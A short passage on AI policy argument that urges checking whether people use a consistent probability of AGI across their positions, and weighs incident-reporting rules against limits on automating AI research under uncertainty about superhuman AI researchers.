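Checking whether someone uses the same probability of AGI in all their arguments is better than guessing at their motives. A politician may call AGI too speculative to justify safety tests, but urgent enough to justify subsidies for beating China to it. These positions are hard to reconcile unless the subsidies have other benefits, such as cheaper computing for ordinary businesses.

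The strength of the objection also depends on the rule. A requirement to report serious incidents is useful for the AI that companies already sell, whatever happens in 2027. A limit on how much AI research companies may automate would cost them a lot and bring most of its benefit if superhuman AI researchers are close, so a legislator who thinks they are decades away has a reasonable argument for waiting. But that legislator would need to be quite sure, because, as in the payoff example, even a 10% chance that such researchers are close can justify a large expense when so much is at stake.
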